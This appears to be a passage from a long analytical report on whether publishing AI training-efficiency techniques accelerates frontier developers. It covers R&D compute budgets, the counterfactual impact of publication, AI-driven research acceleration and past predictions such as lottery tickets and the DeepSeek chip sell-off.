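A technique that improves only small models can still speed up a frontier developer's research, because frontier developers train many small models to decide how to build large ones. DoReMi and hyperparameter transfer depend on such models. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes an Anthropic team, led by Ted Moskovitz, that tries to reduce uncertainty about scaling before the company spends the compute. If small experiments become cheaper, such a team can run more of them, or the company can spend the savings on something else.

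### How much compute goes to research

AI companies spend only a minority of their research and development (R&D) compute budgets on the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share for OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
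|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI's total is an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they went public in January 2026. To estimate what those two companies' final runs cost, Denain and Wu took the training compute of each released model and converted it to dollars:

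cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 for each hour on a chip. At 25 percent and $2.00, a run of 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 costs about $2.2 million. Because companies pay for a model's development months before its release, they matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later.

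MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40 percent of its estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2 percent, though that is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware it owns. The shares are also based on dollars, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably take a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

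The remaining 77 to 90 percent paid for small experiments as well as synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, some of which may have been large. The companies may therefore have spent a lot on small experiments, but the figures don't show how much.

### What halving the cost of pilot runs is worth

Suppose a frontier developer spends half its research budget on pilot runs, which are smaller experiments that guide the design of a larger model. A new method that halves the cost of these runs would free a quarter of the budget, even if it had no benefit at full size. More generally, if pilot runs take a share s of the budget and become k times cheaper, the method frees a fraction s(1 − 1/k) of the budget.

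A quarter of OpenAI's 2024 budget would be $1.25 billion, two and a half times the cost of all the final runs. Halving the cost of the final runs alone would have saved only about $250 million. A reviewer who looks only for a gain at full size could therefore miss the larger saving.

Half the budget is a generous assumption, however, for a method that works only in very small models. At the $175 that Jordan and colleagues spent to match the largest GPT-2, $5 billion would pay for more than 28 million runs. No research team has that many ideas to test, so much of the pilot spending must go to much larger runs. If a developer split its pilot spending equally among runs with a ten-thousandth, a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the final run's compute, a method that worked only at the two smallest sizes would free an eighth of the budget instead of a quarter.

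The pilot runs also have to be a good guide to the final model. A developer who trains small models with one method and the large model with another can't assume that the results carry over. The best choice of training text might stay the same, but the best learning rate probably wouldn't, since even Muon and AdamW need different rules for scaling it. A method that fails at full size is therefore less useful in pilot runs than its savings suggest.

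### Whether many small runs are enough

The research speedup depends on how much compute matters relative to researchers' labor. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If the developer in the example spends the freed quarter on more pilot runs, it gets research that would previously have taken 1.5 times its compute budget. This speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5^0.45, or about 1.20. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute an exponent of about two thirds, which would make the factor 1.31.

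Both calculations treat all research compute as interchangeable, but people disagree about whether it is. Some think researchers can learn most of what they need from many small runs. Others think the important experiments are close to the size of the largest models, and so need more compute with every generation. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating AI research without more hardware.

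*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. This is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labor when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labor can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, progress eventually stalls when only labor increases. Compute and labor substitute easily in the paper's basic model, but not in a version that assumes experiments have to grow along with the frontier model. Because the result depends on this disputed assumption, the data can't settle the question.

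The history of the field gives some reason to doubt that experiments near the size of the largest training runs are the bottleneck. Those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago. If such experiments had been the main limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed. But a leading company's compute budget has also grown enormously, and a company whose budget grows a hundredfold can run just as many experiments at a hundred times the size. This evidence is therefore weaker for any one frontier developer than for the field as a whole.

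Some gains are hard to see in small models. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which researchers tested mainly on small models when it appeared in 2019. Memory was not a serious constraint for those models, so the benefit was not obvious, but developers later used the technique in large models such as PaLM and Falcon. However, a developer could have calculated the memory saving for a large model without training one, and would have needed an experiment only to measure the effect on quality. The switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's is a better example, because two small tests could have suggested that its gain shrinks with scale.

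Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress in efficiency came from a handful of scale-dependent changes. If so, a developer that tested only at one small size could have missed the most valuable ones. Tests at several sizes are more informative. Tian and colleagues, for example, detected the growing advantage of mixture of experts with runs that a frontier developer would consider small. Larger runs are still necessary to catch failures such as SOAP's at 8 billion parameters. Both sides may be partly right, in that small runs are useful for finding and ranking ideas and a few large runs for checking the best of them.

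Cheaper pilot runs can help even if near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, because the developer can spend the savings on more of those experiments. OpenAI's final training runs took about 10 percent of its 2024 budget, so a test costing a tenth as much as all of them together would take about 1 percent. Freeing a quarter of the budget would therefore pay for about 25 such tests. However, a developer who thought near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck would probably not be spending half its budget on small runs.

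*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes settling the question with scaling studies and randomized compute budgets. A company could randomly assign different amounts of compute to similar research teams and compare what they discover. The most informative version would have to happen inside a frontier developer, because no one else can afford near-frontier runs for the better-equipped teams.

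### What speed competitions show

The nanoGPT speedrun produced at least one technique later used to train very large models, the Muon optimizer. Moonshot had to adapt Muon before using it at scale.

Muon's success doesn't show how often speedrun findings carry over to large models. Contestants have a reason to adopt anything that saves time on one particular model, including tricks that work only in short runs or on the contest's hardware. Muon also became well known because it worked in large models, and people have much less reason to write about tricks that failed there. A frontier developer can still test the best contest entries on larger models for a small part of its budget, and an occasional success is enough to justify the expense.

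The price of very small experiments may hardly matter to a frontier developer today. The contest's runs are already so cheap that ideas and researchers' time are the main limit on how many a large company can use. That could change if AI agents propose and run the experiments. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) tested it on a more restricted version of the speedrun as part of an assessment of how well the model could do AI research.

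### When AI agents run the experiments

An agent can write the code for an experiment, start it, read the results and try again without waiting for a researcher. This makes labor more plentiful and leaves compute as the scarcer input. In Greenblatt's formula, 1.5 times the compute speeds up progress by 20 percent however much labor there is. But if labor can't easily replace compute, the effect grows as agents take on more of the work. If labor is so plentiful that progress is nearly proportional to compute, the same increase in compute speeds up progress by almost 50 percent.

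Some of this change has already happened at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

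METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

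The benchmarks mostly cover tasks with clear answers, so they may be a poor guide to messier work. They do include results from models that Anthropic had not released. Those results matter because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be read as showing one jump in ability followed by the old rate of progress.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind the attribution to AI. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, so most of the effect presumably comes from people and AI working together.

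Doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger increase in research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If the two normally grow equally fast and training compute keeps its old pace, the gains from better methods have to grow three times as fast to double the total rate. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3. She then assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of each. If only labor increases, it has to grow by a factor of 4 to 9, which she raises to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

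Tadepalli disagrees about the cause of the acceleration. He argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can expand its experiments without making its final runs grow faster. If Tadepalli is right, a method that makes experiments cheaper helps a frontier developer run more of them, which it is now paying heavily to do.

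However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence that a shortage of near-frontier experiments isn't already holding Anthropic back. Compute could still be important, since a company that keeps buying more of it may never run short.

### When the indirect gain is larger

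Suppose a technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 in small models and none at full size. A developer with little compute that trains small models gets the whole gain at once. If the technique also halves the compute the frontier developer needs for pilot experiments, as in the example, the frontier developer's algorithms improve about 20 percent faster. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the extra gain is a factor of 1.25 after one year and reaches 2 after a little over three years. By then a better technique will probably have replaced this one.

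Developers with little compute may also use less of it on experiments. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of compute makes experiments harder to run, so the saving could be especially valuable to these developers. For a reviewer concerned with the gap between developers, a real advantage for small models will therefore usually outweigh the help to frontier research.

The balance changes if AI agents make experiment compute the main limit. If progress is 50 percent faster instead of 20 percent, the frontier developer's extra gain reaches 2 after about 15 months. This could easily happen while the technique is still in use, particularly if agents test the results of pilot runs on larger models right away.

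The indirect gain can also be larger from the start when a technique improves experiments more than it improves small models. For example, a better way to predict a large model's performance from small runs does little for a developer who can train and tune the intended model directly. Frontier developers can't do that at 10^26 FLOP, so they may get most of the benefit, even though every experiment in the paper used a small model.

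People who don't want to speed up progress on the largest systems at all have to count frontier developers' indirect gain, even when small developers gain more. Before publishing, they should ask whether frontier developers could use the technique in their pilot runs and whether the results would still hold for a model trained without it. A method for fitting a finished model onto a phone would probably be acceptable to them, because it does little to make training experiments cheaper. An optimizer that doubles training speed at a hundredth of frontier compute might not be, even if its advantage disappears at full size.

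## Whether frontier developers already know the technique

Publishing a technique speeds up a frontier developer only if the developer would otherwise have gone without it for a while. If its researchers worked out the same method a year ago, the paper doesn't help them, however large the technique's gain at 10^26 FLOP. A reviewer therefore has to estimate the counterfactual impact of publication, which is the difference it makes compared with not publishing.

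### Estimating counterfactual impact

For a single developer, a rough estimate is the product of three numbers:

months of earlier use = chance it lacks the technique × chance it would adopt it × months until it would have found it anyway

The last two numbers apply only if the developer lacks the technique. "Finding" it covers every route, including a new employee who brings the idea or a later paper by someone else. With a 0.3 chance that the developer lacks the technique, a 0.5 chance that it would adopt it and a six-month wait before it would otherwise find it, publication leads the developer to use the technique 0.9 months earlier on average.

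All three inputs are guesses. Companies don't list the methods they use, and nobody can observe how long a company would have taken to find something it has already read about. Adoption is the easiest to guess, because it depends partly on how hard the technique is to add to an existing training system. Other inputs, also invented but not absurd, give very different answers:

| Developer | Chance it lacks the technique | Chance it adopts it | Months until it finds it | Months of earlier use |
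|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, low guesses | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Frontier, middle guesses | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Frontier, high guesses | 0.6 | 0.8 | 18 | 8.6 |
| Compute-poor | 0.9 | 0.4 | 18 | 6.5 |

The frontier estimates range from under three days to almost nine months. The average is also a little misleading, because in the middle case publication has an 85 percent chance of changing nothing and a 15 percent chance of giving the developer the technique six months early.

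Those six months matter more when the gain is larger. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a 1.2-fold gain is worth about two months of ordinary progress. A developer that gets such a technique six months early is about two months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That lead mostly disappears after the six months, when the developer would have found the technique itself.

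If three frontier developers each have an independent 30 percent chance of lacking the technique, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one lacks it. Publication might then help a close rival catch up with the leader, even if the leader gains nothing from it.

If all the frontier developers already have the technique, publishing it helps mainly everyone else. That is reassuring for people who fear faster progress at the frontier and welcome for people who worry about concentrated power. But people who fear proliferation should be more worried, because compute-poor developers gain something that only the leaders had. If a developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year, like that of the "meek" developer in the earlier example, a technique with a gain of 2 lets it reach each level of capability about six months sooner. Since the frontier gains nothing, the time governments have to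 prepare shrinks by the full six months.

### What frontier developers keep private

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds new compute-equivalent gains, often of about 1.2x, sometimes of about 2x and occasionally of about 10x. He guessed that methods were improving roughly fourfold a year. Reaching that rate with 1.2x gains alone would take seven or eight a year, even if they multiplied perfectly. If he is right, a frontier developer has probably collected many small improvements that outsiders have never seen. A new technique that gives a 1.2x gain over the best public recipe may then give that developer no gain, even if the developer never found that exact technique, because a different private method may already have removed the same inefficiency.

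Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP seems to support this. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). But the disclosure doesn't show how much of that progress came from private methods. In a reply to backslashN, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He halved his estimate of the chips used by assuming a smaller model, less text per parameter and a different number format, none of which requires a secret algorithm. He also infers from the loss of a later model, Opus 5.5, that Anthropic adopted new pretraining methods in 2026, worth perhaps a factor of 3. But we can't tell from a loss figure what those methods are or whether other companies have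 them too.

Until recently, outsiders didn't have frontier developers' loss figures. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's and acknowledged that they would help competitors see where the company stood. Kaplan published Anthropic's in response and noted that companies rarely share such data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. The public learned of this only in November, so anyone who had tried to judge OpenAI's methods that summer would have relied on outdated information. Still, more compute or more text could explain part of the change, and the test data came from OpenAI's own code. The figures are good evidence of progress that outsiders had missed, but not of any particular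 private technique.

Pretraining loss also does not reflect what a company has learned about reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

Better evidence comes from what companies try to protect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in assessing the company's research, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Those developers presumably include OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic seems to believe that even its closest rivals lack some of what it knows. Such secrecy makes it more likely that some frontier developer already has a given technique, but less likely that all of them do.

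### What DeepSeek's papers gave its rivals

DeepSeek published the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, so larger companies could compare them with their own. Amodei, who runs one of those companies, called the innovations genuine and impressive. He singled out how DeepSeek managed the key-value cache and pushed mixture of experts further than before. But he argued that the model's low cost was about what one should have expected.

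Amodei started from the fourfold yearly rate, at which matching a year-old model should cost about a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of 2 in compute, so a training cost eight times lower would still have been on trend. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million, and Amodei put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was five times cheaper. That would be on trend even at a threefold yearly rate, which gives a factor of 6 (3 times 2). Amodei therefore expected American companies to reach similar costs soon through their own progress.

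This is a good argument that DeepSeek had not overtaken its rivals in overall efficiency, but it doesn't show that they knew DeepSeek's methods. Two companies can both become eight times more efficient using different techniques, and each can then still learn from the other's papers. Amodei's wording allows for this, since he expected both American and Chinese companies to use, in training runs costing billions of dollars, any DeepSeek innovations that American companies had not already discovered. His essay is therefore evidence that frontier developers were likely to adopt such methods, but the chance that a frontier developer lacked them remains unclear.

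The papers' benefit to other open developers is easier to see. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 uses latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, and anyone can confirm this from the published model. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model this way, so public evidence of adoption will tend to make open developers look like the main beneficiaries, even when closed developers benefit just as much.

### How quickly others find the same method

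Epoch AI describes two cases in which other researchers quickly caught up with a breakthrough despite limited public information. A small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. DeepSeek-R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1.

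Amodei explains the second case by saying that this kind of reinforcement learning was new, and that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Any company with a strong pretrained model could therefore do the same cheaply. Rivals would presumably take longer to find a method whose benefits appear only in a very expensive run.

These cases make a six-month wait seem plausible, but both groups of followers knew the result was possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since one success can persuade others to put in the effort. A frontier developer gets no such signal about a technique that its inventor keeps quiet. People also hear about breakthroughs that others reproduced, but rarely about private methods that nobody else found. However, a frontier developer has far more compute than the academics who reproduced AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI notes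 that many of the most notable innovations, including Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

Scientists have often made the same discovery independently, which suggests that several people can often find an idea once the groundwork is in place. These discoveries are called simultaneous, but they can be years apart. Leibniz developed calculus about ten years after Newton, and Wallace arrived at natural selection about twenty years after Darwin. Such cases are evidence that someone else will eventually find a technique, but they are little evidence of whether it will take six months or six years.

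How quickly smaller training runs match older results is more relevant evidence, though indirect. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute could match a frontier model 7 to 10 months later. The estimate includes improvements after pretraining, and presumably some distillation, so it doesn't measure how fast people rediscover methods. The forecast for the following year had an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

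Ideas can also spread without anyone rediscovering them. Epoch AI points out that gossip and researchers changing employers carry knowledge in both directions. Many researchers move from universities to frontier companies, so an academic who withholds a technique and then takes such a job may only delay its arrival there. Large companies also still follow the academic literature, which suggests that it sometimes contains ideas new to them.

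Even a company that learns of a method immediately may have to wait for its next training run, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. If publication tells the company about a technique a month early, the benefit can therefore be small in the middle of a run, but much larger if the company would otherwise have started its next run without the technique.

### When gains grow with compute

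Forethought argues that scale-dependent techniques become easier to discover as developers use more compute. A new method has to beat a well-tuned baseline before anyone takes it seriously, and early versions are usually poor. If the method's gain grows with scale, even a poor version can beat the baseline in a larger experiment.

In the earlier worked example, the gain was 2 at 10^18 FLOP and grew by a factor of 1.47 with each tenfold increase in compute. A careless implementation that wasted half its compute would show no gain at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers might drop the idea. At 10^22 FLOP the full gain is about 9, so the same implementation would still be more than four times as efficient as the baseline. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a very bad Transformer might then be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times,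 and developers would almost certainly notice.

If this is right, a frontier developer is more likely to have a scale-dependent technique already, and would probably find it sooner if it doesn't. That partly offsets the larger gain it would get from the technique. Withholding the technique could also lead to a more sudden jump, since a method that gives a 3x gain today might give a 100x gain by the time someone finds it. Forethought therefore doubts plans to slow algorithmic progress while training runs keep growing, such as AI 2040, which would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035.

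The argument is strong for a technique as important as the Transformer but much weaker for an ordinary paper. For example, growing a model during training still had a gain of only 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP. Poor tuning can easily hide a gain of that size, as the dispute over Muon showed. Someone also has to try the idea, and no company can test every idea in a large run.

### Can anyone check?

The belief that frontier developers already know a technique is convenient for a researcher who wants to publish it, and hard to disprove. Employees who know the answer usually can't discuss it, and executives who do discuss it have interests of their own. Amodei described R1 as essentially a replication of o1 and much less interesting than V3. A commenter on *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls*, a repost of his essay, asked about R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning without first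 being trained on worked examples. The commenter wondered whether it was already obvious to the big companies or Amodei was deliberately playing it down. Nobody outside those companies could tell, because he might have written the same essay in either case.

One reply to this objection is that outsiders are few. If frontier developers employ ten equally able researchers for every outsider who hesitates to publish, the outsiders probably account for no more than about a tenth of all progress. This argument is reasonable for the outsiders' work as a whole, but weak for a single technique with an unusually large gain.

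Outsiders can sometimes check whether frontier developers already know a technique. If several open-weight developers use it, frontier developers almost certainly know about it. Finding no open-weight models that use it is much weaker evidence that frontier developers don't know about it, because open weights reveal a model's architecture but not the optimizer or most of the training recipe. Asking a frontier employee is risky, since a question precise enough to get a useful answer may give the technique away.

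A frontier developer may know of a technique without having tested it, or may have tested it and given up because of bad settings. A company that had read about Muon in 2024, for example, could still have learned a lot from Moonshot's later work on adapting it to larger models. The reviewer should ask whether frontier developers already know the paper's large-scale results and working settings, as well as its main idea.

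When it is unclear whether frontier developers already know a technique, a reviewer can consider whether publication would be acceptable in either case. If it seems acceptable whether none or all of them have the technique, the reviewer doesn't need to know. If it seems acceptable only when they already have it, the case for publishing depends on a guess, and preferably someone other than the person who wants to publish should make that guess.

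## How past predictions about who would benefit turned out

Someone who understands an efficiency technique well can still be wrong about who will benefit from it. They may be wrong about how the gain changes with scale, as researchers were when they concluded that mixture of experts would lose its advantage in large models. Even if they are right about scale, they may misjudge who will adopt the technique or how much more people will use AI once it becomes cheaper.

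No systematic audit of such predictions is widely known. The four cases below are famous ones picked by hand, so they can show how predictions go wrong but not how often they do.

### Lottery tickets

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that would have learned about as well if trained alone from the same starting values. To find this "winning ticket", they trained the whole network, deleted the weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values and repeated the process. On small image-recognition tasks, they found winning tickets with less than a fifth of the original weights.

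Frankle and Carbin hoped that researchers would learn to find tickets early in training and so make training cheaper. More enthusiastic readers expected that people without a large company's budget could then train large networks.

Finding a ticket this way, however, requires training the large network first. Suppose each round deletes a fifth of the remaining weights, so that about 11 percent are left after ten rounds. Even on an ideal chip that skips every deleted weight, those ten rounds take about 4.5 times as much compute as training the full network once. The ticket then saves 89 percent of the compute in each later run, so a developer breaks even only after five such runs. Real chips save less. The H100, for example, can skip zeros only when they form a regular pattern, which these tickets lack.

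To make the method work in larger networks, researchers also had to reset the surviving weights to their values from shortly after training began, rather than their initial values, so they still had to train the full network for a while. The prediction that lottery tickets would make training more affordable has been wrong so far. This is fairly clear for large language models, which developers don't generally train this way, but the prediction had no deadline and could still come true.

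The main error was expecting a result from small networks to carry over to large ones in a practical way. Developers did save compute with another technique, mixture of experts, which skips most of the network on each input. They design its separate parts in advance, so chips can run them efficiently. But its gain seems to grow with compute, so this kind of sparsity moderately favors frontier developers.

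### Google's leaked memo

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated an internal memo titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI," according to Fortune (2023). A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on May 4 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and added that they disagreed with it.

Sernau was writing a few weeks after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked. Volunteers had already run language models on a phone and fine-tuned them on a laptop. Fine-tuning a popular model with LoRA cost about $100, so almost anyone could try an idea and share the result for others to build on. Sernau expected these small gains to accumulate until they outweighed the advantage of starting with a larger model, and thought a company that trained a new giant model from scratch would lose them.

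He drew two testable conclusions: that open models "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance, and that people would not pay for a restricted model once free ones were about as good.

Part of Sernau's evidence was a test at Berkeley in which people compared ChatGPT with Koala, an open model with 13 billion parameters. In more than half of the comparisons, they preferred Koala or had no preference. Sernau wrote that the best open models were already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) later compared models from that period on four benchmarks of mathematics, programming and knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, scored 75.7. Llama-2-70B, which Meta released after the memo and which had five times as many parameters as Koala, scored 39.9. Evidently, people could not see in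 a short conversation some of the differences that appeared on harder questions.

Open models did pass GPT-3.5 Turbo's score in July 2024, but with Llama 3.1 405B, a giant model that Meta had trained from scratch. Sernau had called this approach "the hard path." Cheap fine-tuning made open models more useful but didn't replace the expensive training behind them. His prediction that small models would overtake large ones through faster iteration was therefore wrong about scaling.

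It has also been wrong so far about what customers would choose. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, had annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which uses data from two large marketplaces for AI models, reports that open models cost 90 percent less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Many customers therefore pay about ten times as much for a closed model.

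Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though they found that Kimi K3, an open model, may score higher on their own benchmarks. This is evidence against one possible defense of Sernau's claim, that the open models were never quite good enough to test it. Cloutier and colleagues credit the better products built around Fable, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

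Sernau was right about much else. Open models are now very widely used, and one company that hosts them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. His claim about customers has been wrong for more than three years, but his prediction that open models would "eventually" eclipse OpenAI's had no deadline.

### The forecast that leaders would keep their lead

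Later in 2023 Pilz and colleagues predicted nearly the opposite, that large compute investors would "maintain a performance advantage even as capabilities diffuse", provided performance had no ceiling and everyone had equal access to efficiency improvements. They thought the advantage would probably grow, because the largest investors were also raising their spending fastest and keeping some methods private.

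The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is a rough test of this forecast. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This method favors open models because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

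Other estimates fall in a similar range. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) fits a trend to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Source | Period | Basis | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | combined benchmarks | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | combined benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
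| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | combined benchmarks | 93 days |

The lag on any single day depends heavily on who has just released a model. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, Raschka put it 64 days behind. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag at release also varies between models. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. An apparent fall from four months to three is therefore no evidence that open models are catching up.

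Cloutier and colleagues think open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three periods and measure how long open models took to match the first leading model of each. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months. In the current period, which they say began with the first reliable AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period.

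This is compatible with a steady lag behind the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic released models every 51 days on average in the latest period, down from every 120 days in the period before. If a follower takes five months to catch up with a model, about three newer ones may have appeared by then. Three periods are also too few to establish a trend, and the authors had to choose which models and benchmarks represented each one.

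Pilz and colleagues predicted that the leaders would stay ahead, and so far they have. Benchmarks may understate the lead, since companies can hold back stronger models and, as *How far behind are open models?* found, open models do worse on private tests. It is less clear whether the lead is growing. Epoch AI's average rose only from three months to four, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared. A comparison that starts then will show more growth in the lead than one that starts in 2023.

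This forecast was also fairly easy to get right. It would have counted as correct whether the lag was three weeks or three years, and a simple prediction that the leaders of 2023 would still lead would have done as well. The test is also imperfect because the best open-weight models come from companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and Amazon, which are not small. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the gap in capability has stayed about the same because the gap in compute has. That would support the idea that efficiency helps everyone without changing the order, but distillation may also have kept the followers close. The formal model behind the forecast excluded distillation, because under its assumptions nobody could use another developer's system.

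### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

On January 27, 2025, investors reacted to DeepSeek's cheap models by selling shares in companies that supply AI hardware. Nvidia's shares fell almost 17 percent, which removed $592.7 billion from its market value. Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025) quotes the economist Brian Jacobsen saying DeepSeek's success "could mean less demand for chips." It also quotes Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank predicting that cheaper AI would probably mean more AI.

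Cox has been right about the direction of demand for AI chips. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that and grew faster than the rest of the business. Revenue also depends on chip prices, but growth this fast is very hard to reconcile with falling demand. Those who expected efficiency to reduce total demand were almost certainly wrong over this period.

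Judging by share price would lead to a different conclusion, but revenue is the better test of a prediction about demand. Nvidia's shares stood at $142.62 before the DeepSeek fall. They closed at $125.53 on November 20, 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*. An investor who sold just before the DeepSeek fall would have looked wise at that close, but the latest fall followed reports that US regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting, which has nothing to do with efficient models.

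Selling Nvidia shares was an imprecise prediction, because an investor who expected demand to grow by 50 percent instead of 100 percent would also have had reason to sell. Only the people who said demand would fall made a claim that can be refuted with Nvidia's revenue figures.

### The Jevons effect

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to the panic by writing "Jevons paradox strikes again!" (Fortune, 2025). In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons had argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal consumption because people would find many new uses for cheaper power. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) explains that consumption rises only if demand responds strongly enough to price.

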